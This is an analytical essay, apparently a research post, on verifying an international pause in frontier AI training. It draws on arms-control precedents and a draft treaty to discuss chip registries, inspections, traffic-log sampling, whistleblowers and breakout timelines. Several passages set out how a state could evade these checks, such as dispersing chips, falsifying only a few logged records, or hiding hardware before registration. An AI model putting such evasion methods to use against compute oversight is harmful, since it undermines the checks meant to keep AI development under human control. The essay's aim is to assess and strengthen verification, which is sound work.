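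Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of guilt. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection would have revealed how to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They didn't limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little equipment it had.

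The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual solution included a sensor at one factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about secrecy after concluding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, not anything that affected the balance of power.

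Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how expensive the races were but doesn't establish how often inspection problems caused them. Domestic politics and hostility could also have caused some of the races.

Their most surprising result is that if inspections revealed only cheating, two states could always make a deal, even over a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and respond at least as quickly as it would have without a deal. This is less reassuring for an AI pause, because a state that has stopped its own training would probably respond more slowly than one that never stopped.

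### What an inspector would see in a data center

An inspector looking for a banned training run would want to see the chips, network traffic, training code and data. From these she could work out how much computing power the country had, which techniques its engineers used and what its customers were doing. She would also learn where the cooling and power systems were, which a saboteur would need to know under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If security failed, she could also copy the models, whereas an inspector at a missile factory could not take a missile away with her.

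Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on building that material into bombs. Production takes a few large plants and a lot of time, while a state could build the bombs quickly at any of its military bases. Large data centers are like the plants, but research on better training methods is more like bomb assembly, so a ban on that research should be much harder to verify.

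They also expect inspection to be less dangerous in a country where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites. American data centers fit that description better than Chinese ones, but they fit it less well as AI companies do more secret work for the armed forces.

### Five ways to check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, has published an unusually detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty starts with a chip registry. Within 120 days, each country would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

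A chip registry detects chips that go missing. Governments could start one for new chips fairly soon, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory they need. Older chips would be harder to register because nobody has a complete list of them. A country could evade the registry by hiding chips before it began, smuggling them, or making them at home, and China's chip industry is growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also includes inspections of chip factories and shared export controls, but cautions that such controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

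In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such cooperation could help track chips, but neither Taiwan nor China signed the accord.

Intelligence agencies can already use satellites and measurements of electricity use without permission from the country under suspicion. Scher and colleagues think the agencies could locate most large sites in days or weeks. These methods can't show what a building is computing, and a country that wanted to cheat could spread its chips over many small sites or put them in a factory that already uses a lot of power.

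On-site inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and confirm that a machine is off. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and it already inspects nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* treats that arrangement as a possible precedent but warns that Chinese regulators often lack the independence to enforce even national law. The obvious way to evade inspectors is to leave a site undeclared, so they also need the right to visit suspicious places at short notice, the kind of access states have resisted most.

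Checking what the chips compute is the least mature method and probably the most important, because a permitted data center could be doing banned work. As a crude check, inspectors could require slow cables between chips, since training with 2025 techniques needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A new training method might get around this limit.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a finer check. Devices on the network record the traffic, the operator commits to a log that it can't later change, and reviewers examine random samples on isolated computers. If reviewers check one record in a thousand and always recognize a false one, they would almost certainly catch an operator that had falsified 10,000 records. They would miss one that had falsified only 100 about 90% of the time, so the method works well against a large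 training run but badly against small experiments.

Cryptography might reduce how much reviewers see. Lawfare explains how one side could run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special hardware in each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides trust to do the checking. These tools would be the AI equivalent of the missile sensor, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues, using an earlier estimate, expect secure chip-based mechanisms to take two to five years, with weaker versions possible in months. Amodo, which is building such tools, asks governments and companies in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* which claims they most want to check, which suggests the work is still at an early stage.

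Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal secret research that uses few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so investigators could keep track of many of them. This requires little new technology, but it depends on people being free to talk, and a state could isolate its researchers or threaten their families. Automated research would also weaken the method, since a program that needs 20 people has fewer potential whistleblowers than one that needs 2,000. Investigators also need to know what to ask about, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the same institute, leaves open which research an agreement should ban.

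### Detection against breakout

A pause holds only if the other side can detect a violation and respond before the violator gains the prohibited capability. Scher and colleagues calculate how long a training run would take on 16 chips, and the same arithmetic gives the times for larger hidden clusters. The table covers runs of 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft agreement would allow, and 10²⁶, the size at which Biden's executive order required companies to report.

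| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | How easy to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

Clusters that are hard to find are also slow, but the computing needed to train an equally capable model has been falling about threefold a year as researchers find better methods. After two years of secret research at that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could match a 10²⁶ run in about four months instead of three years. If AI systems did much of the research and tripled its pace, the same chips would need only about six weeks after a single year. A small hidden team might not keep up with the historical rate, since it would have few chips for experiments. Because better methods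 could make hidden training this much faster, Scher and colleagues want to ban some research as well as large training runs.

Training is only part of breakout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors take nine months to detect a secret program, the honest government takes three more to confirm the finding and decide what to do, and its response, such as resuming its own training or disabling the site, takes another six. The response would be complete 18 months after the secret program began.

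| Situation | Research | Training | Turning the model into military power | Breakout time | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, physical weapons | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Research three times faster | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | −2 |
| Human researchers, cyberattack | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Faster research, cyberattack | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Better detection alone isn't enough in the last case. Even if monitors found the program after one month, confirming it and responding would take nine more, and the cheating side would finish at the same time. The honest side therefore also has to decide faster. The precedents for this are poor. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese armed forces didn't connect a crisis-line call from the American defense secretary during the 2023 spy balloon incident. According to VOA, the channel for reporting AI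 incidents was still not working in mid-November 2026.

Monitors with an 11% chance of finding the program each month would take about nine months on average, but in the first row they would be too late about 17% of the time. In the earlier worked example, a leader who put the risk of disaster from racing at 20% and assumed that its rival would certainly cheat tolerated no more than a 12% chance of late detection, so it would refuse a 17% chance.

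The calculation leaves out the models a country already has. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to take effect before any AI system could substantially automate AI research. Once such a system exists, they write, governments must control its use as well as the training of its successors. In a late pause, inspectors might therefore need to know what the National Security Agency was using its models for. I doubt that the agency or its Chinese counterpart would accept this.

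### What armed forces might ask for

No armed force has published its conditions for supporting an AI pause. The terms below are the author's inference from the four safeguards the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963, and no official has proposed them as a package.

| Possible term | Why it would win military support | How it would weaken the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Continued safety and defensive research | Armed forces could keep repairing networks and learning to control the models they use | A team that finds flaws to repair can also exploit them, and better control methods can make stronger models more usable |
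| Retained staff and computing capacity | The country would not lose the people and machines it would need if the pause ended | The same people and machines would shorten a secret program |
| Readiness to resume training | A violation would no longer mean permanent defeat | Each side would see the other's preparations and suspect a breakout |
| Better intelligence on rivals | Commanders would trust a pause more if their own agencies could check it | Information on rival data centers could also help in planning attacks on them |

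The third term is the most valuable, but it can also help a state that cheats. In the first row of the example, a state that could restart training in two months instead of six would have ten months to spare. But if the rival got the same term, and keeping its research teams intact saved its secret program four months, the margin would fall back to six months. Readiness helps the pause only to the extent that it speeds up an honest response more than it speeds up cheating.

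Negotiators could shift that balance by making each side's readiness to restart visible to the other. Each side might keep its reserve chips switched off in declared buildings, under the other's cameras. It could restart them quickly, but the rival would know within hours. Scher and colleagues already include a rule that would fit this arrangement, requiring owners to turn off chips if inspectors can't verify their use. Staff are harder to monitor, and the first term makes it harder still, because a researcher with a legitimate job in AI safety has a good excuse for reading about almost anything.

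Intelligence gathering would probably do the least damage to the pause if agencies kept their spies out of the inspection teams. The CIA used inspections in Iraq to help people plotting against Saddam Hussein, and any government that remembers this will look closely at the inspectors it admits.

### What the treaty drafts offer

Scher and colleagues offer less of what a defense ministry would want. Their draft would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than leading 2025 models used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval. Countries could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

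The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of its technical body considers safe. None of the listed examples is military. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so an American commander who wanted to substantially retrain a model for a new war would need China's consent.

Other provisions would trouble the Pentagon more:

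- A developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- The treaty's council could use devices in the chips to disable them if it could not verify compliance.
- The council could limit annual chip production.
- The United States would give up its lead in AI, a cost that Scher and colleagues accept.

The chip devices are the kind of outside control that both governments already fear. It might help to adopt a softer provision that lets inspectors rely more on automated checks at sites sensitive for national security, with less physical access for foreigners. Each ministry would welcome that provision for its own data centers but distrust it at the other's.

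Under the draft, surprise inspections need the council's approval, and the council decides by consensus. Because the council would begin with only the United States and China, this rule, taken on its own, would let a country suspected of cheating block an inspection of itself. The two countries could still rely on their own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft supports, but negotiators would do better to let either member order a limited number of inspections.

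The penalties for a violation start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can end with other countries disrupting the violator's AI projects. Defense officials may prefer this to a treaty that relies on promises, though they would ask who decides that a violation is serious enough to justify disruption. Katzke and Futerman expect such force to be unnecessary, because leaders who understand that a race is likely to end in war would comply out of fear. That holds only if the leaders on both sides understand this, and a defense ministry would plan for the case in which one doesn't.

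The widest gap may be over duration. Under the draft, a pause would last until the dangers had passed, possibly for decades, and Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. In Gan's model, a pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, partly because both sides keep accumulating computing power. The draft addresses this accumulation by restricting research and allowing limits on chip production, but those restrictions would remove the skilled teams and spare capacity that reassure a general. The armed forces would more readily accept a shorter pause that both sides had to renew, but each renewal would be a dangerous moment.

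Kimmel, a former American diplomat, discusses a scenario called Plan A, in which countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He is skeptical, partly because Chinese leaders appear to be building toward nuclear parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position. If they think about AI in the same way, they would consider a pause only after catching up, and by then the American lead that Stanley wants to protect would be gone.

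Better preparation could make a late agreement quicker to reach. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by exchanging information and build up to the full treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends setting up an incomplete inspection system early, so that states could close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted a deal. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, compare several approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) and conclude that the approaches still need testing with governments and industry.

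The governments have done much less. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's leading companies now supply the information that even an incident channel would need. They put the annual budget of the American government's main AI testing center at $15 million, about a sixth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. China has no comparable central body.
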